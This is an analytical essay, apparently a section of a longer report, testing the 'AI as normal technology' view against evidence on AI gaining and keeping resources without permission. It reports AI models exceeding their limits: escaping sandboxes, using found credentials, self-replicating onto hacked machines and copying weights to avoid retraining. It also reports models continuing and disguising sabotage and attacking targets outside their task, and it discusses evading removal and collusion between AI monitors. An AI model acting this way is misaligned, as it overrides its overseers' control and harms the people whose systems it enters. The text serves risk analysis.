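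A computer can check a formal proof, much as it can check whether a chess position is checkmate, so an AI system can practise mathematics millions of times without risk to anyone. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* gives the general rule that AI will beat humans at any task with sufficiently clear criteria for success. Whether a theorem is true also doesn't depend on chance, so no irreducible error keeps AI's performance close to people's. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all this without giving up their predictions about elections and persuasion.

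However, they attributed AI's advantage in chess to speed, and speed alone seems a poor explanation of mathematics. Generations of mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis but lacked the necessary idea. Mathematics therefore adds to their list of exceptions and suggests a different rule for what belongs on it. If the rule is that a task has clear success criteria, the list could also include programming and finding security flaws, since it is clear whether a program runs or an intruder gets in.

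The events of 2026 are also a reason to be cautious about forecasts. By November AI had passed the top mathematicians, though in June it would have been reasonable to say that it had approached their level and might stop there.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it was time to panic if, for example, AI agents broke out of containment or AI solved one of the Clay Millennium Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Both have now happened, and he is impatient with people who respond by choosing a new sign (Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*). Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this complaint. They compare AI research to climbing a mountain with false summits, where solving each test shows what it left out, so some revision of the tests is to be expected. This is a fair point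 about an exam such as the bar, which stands in for a lawyer's work, but it is less convincing about the Riemann hypothesis, because proving theorems is the work of a mathematician.

The proof does not address power. Mathematicians had little of it even when they were the best in the world at their subject. Fortune (2026) reports that US federal funding for mathematics research has fallen by roughly 72% under the Trump administration's cuts. Mathematicians' skill at proving theorems did not enable them to prevent this.

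But some mathematics is useful to an intruder. Cryptography, which protects passwords and payments, depends on some mathematical problems being too hard to solve. Willison mentions that Anthropic used Claude in July to discover cryptographic weaknesses, at a cost of $100,000 in computing. A rogue system that found a serious weakness first could use it to break into other people's accounts. Whether it would succeed depends on how fast defenders, who can also use AI, find and repair such weaknesses.

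### When people simply defer to the AI

Bauschard (2026) writes in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that an Anthropic mathematician produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude. Lin treats results like this as evidence that machines have surpassed people. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat the same proof as a human achievement, since a person used a tool to produce it. In his July 2026 conference address in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said he hoped for a "co-superintelligence" of humans and AI.

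If every success of AI counts as a success of the people using it, the claim that AI can't outperform people who use AI is always true. A person can always copy the AI's answer, so the pair will do at least as well as the AI alone unless the person interferes. Even in chess, a beginner who plays every move the best program recommends is as good as the program. But Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a case where AI far outperforms people, so they must sometimes mean people without an equally strong AI.

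Their forecasting prediction is much easier to test, because it compares AI with trained people who have at most "simple automated tools". The guide makes it a little harder to test by saying that advances in AI can improve both sides of the comparison. If the simple tools came to include a bot as good as the AI that people were compared with, the prediction could not be proved wrong. To keep the prediction meaningful, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to say in advance which tools count as simple.

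A more informative question is what the person adds. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system's forecasts were slightly worse than the market's, but a combination of the two was better than the market alone, so each must have captured information that the other missed. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of partnership in mind. In chess, however, the person adds nothing, and de Neufville thinks the question in forecasting is now how much human supervision the bots still need.

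The difference matters for safety because people who contribute something of their own can notice when their AI is wrong or working against them. But if people can keep up with a hostile AI only by doing whatever their own AI recommends, they have to be sure that their own is friendly. The bank's security staff would then be relying on the alignment of their own system, which Narayanan and Kapoor hoped to avoid.

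### The people an AI would actually face

Even if the best-equipped people can match any AI, a system seeking power could avoid them and target an accounts clerk at a small supplier, or a hospital that hasn't updated its software in years. In mid-2026 AI assisted only about one work hour in sixteen in the United States, so a fraudulent message would usually reach an employee who was working without it. Some protections, such as email filters, work whether or not the employee uses AI. Still, the normal technology view holds that slow adoption limits how much power people give to AI, but slow adoption also limits how many people have AI's help when they need it.

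People defending against a rogue AI may only have help from a weaker model, because AI companies often keep their most advanced systems to themselves at first. A rogue system from inside a leading company would therefore start out more capable than the AI available to almost everyone else. The company's own staff could use the same model or its successor, but they might not be able to trust either one.

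Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is most plausible for organisations that have skilled people, current AI and time to think. An intelligence agency or a large bank may qualify, and so would the coalition of governments and companies that would probably form against an AI once people knew what it was doing. The claim is much less plausible for whoever the AI chose to approach first, so people are more likely to match the AI late in an attempted seizure than at the start.

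## Whether AI can gain and keep resources without permission

An AI system that picked the least prepared target might get in easily and still end up with very little. Taking power without permission involves four stages:

1. gaining access to something that people did not give it, such as a company's payments system;
2. surviving attempts to remove it;
3. increasing its resources, chiefly money and computers;
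4. turning those resources into lasting control over people or infrastructure.

An AI that succeeds at one stage of gaining resources may fail at the next, because both the task and the opponents change. To get into the payments system, it has to find one weakness before anybody notices. To stay there, it has to keep its access when people know about it and can change the passwords or unplug the machine. To grow, it needs customers, or a place to keep stolen money where no bank will freeze it. Even a million dollars would not give it control of a power station, because the people who run the station can refuse its orders.

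### Getting into networks

Researchers have measured AI's ability to gain access to computer systems far better than the other abilities it would need to gain and keep resources without permission. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models exercises that require finding a weakness in a computer system and using it to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time.

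These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

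Small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of finishing a 32-step operation. If every step were equally hard and the model had one chance at each, finishing 3 times in 10 would take a success rate of about 96.3% per step, because 0.963³² is about 0.3. Finishing 6 times in 10 would take about 98.4%. Ten attempts are too few to measure a completion rate precisely, since a model whose true rate was anywhere between about 11% and 60% could plausibly finish three times in ten.

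AISI told the models to attack and gave them access to the network, so the range mostly measures how well a model spreads through a network after someone has let it in. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

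AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, so the measure now gives little information about their limit. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the corporate attack (The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*).

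An escaped system would not have to steal an open model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind the closed ones. On the corporate range, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. A full attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5.

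The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, which, unlike simulated networks, had no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a mobile phone. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the hardest category. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place.

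OpenAI's own conclusion in *Path to Astra* (2026) seems stronger. The company rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model had the source code, research tools and up to 64 helper agents. It first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

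Irregular and OpenAI set different tasks, so their results need not conflict. Together they show that an AI system can find serious flaws in good software, at least when people supply what it needs. Neither tested whether an AI system could use such a flaw against an organisation whose security staff were watching. How long each flaw remained useful would also depend on how quickly defenders found and fixed it.

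Even without defenders, an AI that breaks into a network often gets no further. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes an AI system that automatically builds test networks in which an attacker has to use each machine it captures to reach the next. The paper tested leading models on 1,148 of these networks and found that they were substantially better at breaking in early on than at continuing to advance through the network.

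### Two readings of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to selected defenders because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its testing, calls it the company's most capable model to date, and says it is both the best-aligned and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients to much more dangerous places. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the risk of significant harm from the model's misaligned actions at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

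Earlier versions of the model had searched for login details, given themselves wider permissions and used resources that people had deliberately made unavailable. One escaped from a restricted environment and then posted about its success on public websites. Another shut down more computing jobs than a user had asked it to. Anthropic said that nearly all the severe incidents involved these earlier versions, and that the final model was "greatly improved", although reckless and deceptive behaviour did not seem to be completely absent.

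Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers should pay attention to these incidents, and not only to what criminals might ask the model to do. They wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that had already listed warning signs that people might lose control of AI. They match Anthropic's findings to signs on that list, including deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources. They also cite AISI tests in which researchers started the model partway through an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and often disguised what it was doing, but it did not begin any sabotage by itself in those tests.

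Kapoor, by contrast, thinks the model fits the history of bug-finding tools. Programs that search software for flaws are decades old, and both attackers and defenders use them. If Mythos Preview is a better tool of this kind, the important questions are who gets to use it and how quickly people fix the flaws it finds. Other sceptics have questioned whether it was exceptional. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their observation that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

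The two readings concern different questions and could both be right. Kapoor reasonably compares the model's ability to find flaws with that of earlier tools. But this comparison doesn't explain the incidents, because an ordinary bug-finding program does not search for passwords to get around a restriction on its work. Verma and Tkeshelashvili do explain the incidents, but they acknowledge that some of the failures could have arisen without any hidden goal. A model that shuts down too many jobs while finishing a task is dangerous in a different way from one that is trying to stay in operation.

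In its system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after developers disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Copying a model onto another computer

An AI system that has broken into a computer can try to install a copy of itself there. To do this, it needs its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, and a machine with enough specialised chips to run them.

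*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2026 test of the whole process by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities. The researchers told models to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there, with no human help after the first instruction. The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, an open model. The table gives results only for runs in which the model did not refuse the task.

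| Model | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 |

Claude Opus 4 broke in every time but left a working copy only twice. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 broke in no more often but left a working copy in 81% of runs. Success at breaking in was therefore a poor predictor of what a model could do afterwards, though the gap between the two abilities narrowed quickly. GPT-5.4 left a working copy in 12 of 36 runs, while the two earlier GPT-5 models never did.

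The targets were very easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder would rarely find them on a real system. The researchers also told the model which machine to attack and made sure that machine had suitable chips. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding suitable machines that are reachable over the internet and badly protected. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking (Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

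In one run, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B made further copies. The model spread from a machine in Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. This was a single demonstration, and they had prepared each machine in advance. When they measured how often Qwen models could produce a copy and start it on the next target without outside help, two models succeeded in a combined 3 of 48 runs, or about 6%.

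### Surviving attempts at removal

Copies make removal harder because defenders have to find all of them. But a group of copies grows only if each one makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. If a share *p* of attempts succeeds and a copy has time for *n* attempts, the condition is

*n* × *p* > 1.

At a success rate of 6%, each copy needs 17 attempts. At 81%, it needs only two.

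Air and colleagues found that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a security firm's estimate that organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. Ten days would allow about 240 attempts at an hour each, but the system would also need to find that many unprotected machines with expensive chips. It might also be detected sooner. The Qwen model with the larger set of weights had to move about 119 gigabytes to each new machine and then keep the chips busy, and the owner could notice both. However, the researchers warn that such activity looks normal in companies that work with AI, which are also the most likely to have the chips.

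Nobody attempted the removal discussed above. Palisade's test ended when the copy answered a question, and no one tried to find the copy or shut it down.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025), an earlier set of tests, came closer to measuring persistence. It divided self-copying into 86 tasks covering how a system might obtain resources, take its weights, install them elsewhere and keep running for a long time. The five models tested could rent computers from cloud companies and take weights out of a simple security setup. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and other companies run on customers, and to set up copies that would last.

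Air and colleagues note that the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A 7% chance of success per try is enough to meet that standard, which is generous for a system trying to stay hidden because repeated failures could expose it. A bank, for example, might well investigate a customer it had turned away nine times. The tests also used simulated payment and cloud services where possible. AISI, which developed the tests, said that a model that failed some of the tasks probably could not copy itself in the real world, but that passing them all would not guarantee that it could.

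AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later tracked models on a simplified version of these tasks, and their success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble getting new computing resources and keeping access to them (Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*). It made that judgement in December 2025, before the models with the largest gains in hacking ability came out.

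The best evidence about removal comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models rebuilt a communication channel that OpenAI's staff had unknowingly wiped, but both companies detected the intrusion and stopped it.

Developers have reduced the role of self-copying in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that it no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model, and that Anthropic has dropped it from the abilities that trigger a stronger level of protection. These changes would make sense if copying were harmless without the other stages, but they seem less sensible if copying makes a system hard to remove.

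### Earning money and getting more computers

An escaped system could pay for its own computing if it earned enough. At the prices Air and colleagues give, the chip that runs the smaller Qwen models rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. The larger model needs a pair of more powerful chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 a month. A human freelancer could earn the smaller sum, so a modest system would not need an unusually successful business to keep running. The most capable models would need much more hardware.

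In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in the company's office, an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and people did the physical work. The shop lost money in its first trial, but that trial used an early 2025 model, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could earn.

A more recent experiment shows that an agent can get an app published but still relies on people. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked an agent to publish an app in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a simple breathing-exercise app, write a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything for review. Apple accepted the app ten days later.

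The agent needed people to intervene five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules or a technical crash. For example, Apple blocks software from completing one of its security checks, and the researchers had to approve the release. Only one reflected a weakness of the agent, which asked for help because it couldn't find login details the researchers had given it. The researchers worried that their instructions may have encouraged the agent to avoid asking for help, even if that meant inventing data.

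It is reasonable not to count the other four interventions against the agent when measuring its ability, but they matter more than the one that was its fault when judging whether it could acquire resources without permission. An escaped system would have no developer account in a real person's name and nobody to complete the security check, so it would have to deceive someone or pay a helper. Even after it published an app, people would still have to buy it.

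Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about outside limits is stronger here than for gaining access, because app stores, banks and customers must each accept a system, knowingly or not, before it can run a business. A system that steals doesn't need customers, but its victims have a reason to look for it, which makes it harder for the system to survive attempts to remove it.

Capturing more computers is another form of growth. The Palisade demonstration is the clearest case, with the number of machines running the model rising from one to four in under three hours. But the researchers had rented those machines. Outside a test, an AI would have to take computers from owners who would want them back.

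### Ability and inclination

Almost all these tests measured ability by telling a model what to do. A model that copies itself 81% of the time when a researcher tells it to may never do so unasked. A model could also try to acquire resources and be bad at it.

GPT-5.4 refused Palisade's task in 46 of 82 runs. It left a working copy in a third of the runs in which it cooperated, or 15% of all runs. The researchers could change how often models refused by presenting the task as a competition or a safety test. Refusals are therefore some evidence about a model's inclinations, but they don't show that those inclinations are stable.

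When AISI published its trends report, it had seen no model spontaneously try to copy itself, but researchers have provoked attempts by giving models a reason to do so. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights to an outside computer in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a comparison group. The setting was artificial, and the model is old. Still, the result shows that a threat to a model's goals can produce the behaviour the seizure objection predicts.

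More recent evidence concerns models that exceed their instructions while doing a job. OpenAI says the models in the Hugging Face incident took "dangerous actions that no human directed" while pursuing a task people had set. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, confirmed that the models were mainly trying to cheat on a test and rarely tried to deceive humans.

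OpenAI then tested for this tendency by giving models extremely hard hacking tasks and leaving tempting targets nearby that were outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products.

AISI got a less reassuring result from the same model. Gooding reports that AISI gave Astra difficult tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked simulated software projects unrelated to its assignment, sometimes creating fake identities to win the developers' trust. When AISI explicitly prohibited internet use, attacks fell to 2 of 500 runs. Other AI models simulated everything Astra did, so no real project was at risk.

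OpenAI's zero and AISI's 12% cannot both describe how Astra behaves in general. The results most likely differ because OpenAI's test resembled problems the company had worked to correct after the incident, while AISI's presented a different kind of opportunity. OpenAI cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. AISI's figure has the familiar weakness that Astra often recognised it might be in a simulation.

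OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated tasks taken from its staff's everyday use of its coding agent. OpenAI flagged 34 cases of more serious misbehaviour, or about one in 1,600 tasks, less than half the number for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a login credential and used it to read Slack messages, much like the system in the earlier example that finds a payments password in a mailbox. Because companies run a great many tasks, even this low rate could produce many such cases.

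Still, a system that takes a password to finish a job has little reason to keep the access afterwards, so it would be inclined to complete the first stage but not the others. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, at least for now. Air and colleagues expect this to change as developers train models to pursue longer-term goals, which give a system more reason to keep running and gather resources. The recent incidents do not yet show such a change. AISI's test shows that prohibiting an action works much better than not mentioning it. A prohibition would help against an overeager system, but much less against one whose aims conflicted with it.

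### Lasting control

Lasting control would mean that people could not take back what the system had gained, or no longer dared to. The closest test of this is AISI's second cyber range, "Cooling Tower". *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which operates machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested did not get past the office computers that lead to the machinery. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

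As on the corporate range, AISI told the model to attack and nobody defended the system. The result suggests that AI could disrupt poorly protected infrastructure, which would be serious. But the exercise ended when the attack succeeded. In a real plant, the operators could disconnect the network, run equipment by hand or cut the power. The AI would then have caused damage without gaining control. It could try to stop the operators by threatening more damage or persuading them to cooperate, but the exercise did not test this because it included no operators.

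The evidence does not show that AI systems can complete the second stage, surviving attempts at removal. They can gain access to weakly defended networks and install working copies of a model on unprotected machines, but nobody tried to remove them in these tests, and the people who tried in the Hugging Face incident succeeded. The little evidence about growth and lasting control comes from trials in which people supplied the accounts, the computers or an undefended target.

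## Whether defences can keep pace

Most tests of AI hacking have had no defenders. A real organisation would look for the same flaws as the attacker, fix them and watch for intruders, and it could use AI for all of this. How far an AI system could get without permission therefore depends partly on whether an advance in AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders, which is known as the attack-defence balance.

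### Who gains from a better search

People usually argue that attackers have the advantage because a large computer system may have a million possible entry points, and an attacker needs only one weak one. Narayanan thought this was too simple when he discussed it with Cotra in April 2025. Defenders can automate the same search, and they have several layers of protection, so one weak point need not expose everything.

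Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and its developer finds 18 of them with an AI model. If the developer repairs all 18, an attacker with the same model may find nothing, because the remaining two are flaws the model tends to miss. An attacker with a better model might find both. If the developer repairs only three of the 18, an attacker could find the other 15 with the same model.

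Narayanan said that if attackers gained more than defenders as AI became more capable, he would be convinced that there is a level of capability at which people should consider slowing down. He did not see this happening in any field at the time. In their policy advice, he and Kapoor say that restricting AI that finds software flaws would be counterproductive unless the balance shifts towards attackers.

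### Two DARPA competitions

To measure the balance, researchers need attackers and defenders to act against each other. DARPA, the US military's research agency, arranged this in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition between automated systems that ended in 2016. Each system had to keep complex software secure continuously, so being good at a single defensive technique was not enough. The systems also had to respond in seconds instead of days or weeks, which Narayanan thinks defenders must do to have the advantage. He told Cotra it was "really unfortunate" that, as far as he knew, nobody had repeated the competition.

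DARPA held a later contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in August 2025. In the final, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. This supports Narayanan's view that AI can help with defence, including repairs. But the contestants did not attack one another, so the contest did not test defence against an active attacker. The AI Security Institute's tests had a similar limit, because no one was defending the simulated networks.

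### Repairs through Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model it had kept from the public, to about 50 partners who build and maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a month the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

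Repairs to open-source software went more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than a thousand projects itself and reported flaws to their maintainers, who are often volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

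Cornelißen (2026) checked Anthropic's figures in *Glasswing* and found that by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629. Over the previous five months, the share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. In that period, Anthropic reported more than six flaws for every one that maintainers patched.

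VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number, 217 repairs. VulnCheck counted only the flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, whereas the 629 includes every reported flaw for which a patch has since appeared. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own software. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so both have a commercial interest in how people interpret the numbers.

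The backlog probably overstates the danger. Anthropic (2026) counts a finding as a true positive even if it duplicates another or the maintainers decide not to fix it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severely. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

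VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly listed flaws credited to Anthropic. This is mildly encouraging, but flaws are usually published only after a patch exists. Attackers would be more interested in the thousands that remain unpatched.

Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, but defenders must also confirm, report and repair them. Anthropic says this further work now limits progress. If AI kept getting better at finding flaws while people repaired them no faster, each advance would help attackers more than defenders. That is close to the shift that Narayanan said would persuade him.

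However, repairs can be much faster when the right people are in charge. Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, has repaired 400 open-source flaws through a central project called Lightwell (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). The delay therefore seems to come largely from how people organise repairs. They can change this, so Glasswing's example of defenders falling behind doesn't show that they must.

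### Proving that a flaw is absent

A mathematical proof can show, within limits, that no flaws remain in a program, which a search for flaws can't do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers use to build larger programs. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

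*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. This shows only that the software survived the inputs it was given, while Claude's proofs cover every input up to a certain size. A conventional program checks each step of the proofs, so people don't have to trust Claude's reasoning.

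This could greatly help defenders, because even the most capable attacker can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. But the guarantees cover only 239 specific entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The x86 processors in many ordinary computers are harder to model. In October 2026 the security company Zellic announced what it believes is the first published proof covering the behaviour of a complete x86 program of its kind (Leip, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026).

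Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its own model and its specification, which states precisely what the program should do. A proof that a bank's login page never crashes would not protect an employee who types the password into a fake login page.

### Fixes that nobody has installed

Even a perfect repair protects only the organisations that install it. Anthropic's May update says there is often a long lag between the discovery of a flaw and the time when most users have the patch, though it gives no figures. As an illustration, suppose that half the remaining organisations install a fix every 30 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is

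0.5^(*t*/30).

If the share of organisations still exposed halves every 30 days, about 794 of a thousand would be exposed after 10 days and about ten after 200 days. An attacker may need only one of those ten. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw that the patch fixed, and Anthropic says models like Mythos Preview make finding and exploiting flaws much faster and cheaper.

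Relying on defences is awkward for the normal technology view, because the organisations it expects to adopt AI slowly also have to install patches and adopt AI security tools. A hospital that takes years to approve an AI system for diagnosis may also take years to approve one that watches its network, but an intruder doesn't need the hospital's approval. Slow adoption limits how much authority institutions give AI, but it also leaves them exposed for longer to an AI system that acts without authorisation.

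Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem, since they want policymakers to give defenders incentives to adopt AI, but those incentives have to work through the same institutions. Narayanan has also said that defences should respond in seconds, and taking two weeks to write a patch and months to install it falls far short of that.

### What a break-in is worth

Defenders of the normal technology view can reasonably reply that many fixes don't have to wait for each organisation to decide to install them. When a company repairs its browser or cloud service, it can protect most of its users automatically. If automatic updates protected 60% of organisations on the first day and the rest followed the same 30-day pattern, about 32% would still be exposed after 10 days, instead of 79%.

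This is especially valuable for shared software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to make a fake bank website look legitimate. The wolfSSL developers have since patched the flaw, and one patch can in principle protect all those devices. But each device still has to receive the update, which is harder for factory equipment than for a phone.

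Some protections also work before anyone has written a patch. Anthropic recommends requiring a second sign-in check and keeping detailed logs for this reason. Mythos Preview helped a bank taking part in Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

A system trying to take power would face the same problem on a larger scale. Even if it got into the email of every company in a country, it wouldn't command the army or run the power stations. This is a strong reply to the idea that one successful intrusion could be enough to take power. The reply is weaker if an attacker uses a flaw in shared software against thousands of organisations at once, because their security staff might then have to rely on AI to respond quickly enough.

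### Could the defenders' AI help the attacker?

The bank's defence worked because its AI did what the bank wanted. Such a defence would fail if misaligned systems coordinated against people, as Cotra fears they might. For this reason, the AI Futures Project argues that the attack-defence balance is the wrong way to assess the risk from misalignment. It worries that all AI systems will be misaligned unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

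Even if every system were misaligned, they wouldn't necessarily cooperate. Two systems that both disregard people's wishes may have different goals. If the bank's AI mainly acts to keep itself running, letting an intruder in could get it replaced. To work together, the two systems would need to recognise a common interest, communicate without people noticing and have some reason to expect each other to keep a bargain.

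There is little evidence that AIs would team up against their users. The deal between American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* is fiction. Models can work in teams when people tell them to, as the helper agents did in OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't show that they would do so against their users. There is also limited evidence that one AI can monitor another. An OpenAI monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, but that single success doesn't show how a monitor would respond to an agent that tried to persuade it to collude.

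Researchers could test this more directly by planting misbehaviour in one model's work and counting how often another model lets it pass in review. It would be a bad sign if reviewers let more pass from copies of themselves than from other developers' models, or if they let more pass when they could exchange messages with the model under review.

Cooperation between attacking and defending AIs would be more likely if they were copies of the same model, or if one had helped to train the other. It would also be more likely if developers trained models to pursue long-term goals and let them communicate freely. Defenders could reduce the danger by using models from several developers and limiting contact between them. They could also rely where possible on tools without goals, such as simple spam filters.

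Machine-checked proofs are useful here because a misaligned AI can't get a false proof past a sound checker. It could still write a specification that doesn't rule out a flaw it wants to keep, so people would have to read the specification. Patches carry more risk, since an AI could hide a new flaw in a patch that fixes an old one.

Human review can catch such tricks, but it also slows repairs. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It now lets projects choose to receive reports that no person has reviewed. A false report mostly wastes a maintainer's time, but there will be the same pressure to skip human review of patches. Defenders who have to act faster can check less, so they depend more on their AI being aligned. If defences responded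 in seconds, people could only set limits in advance on what the AI may do and examine its actions afterwards.

### Wide access or limits

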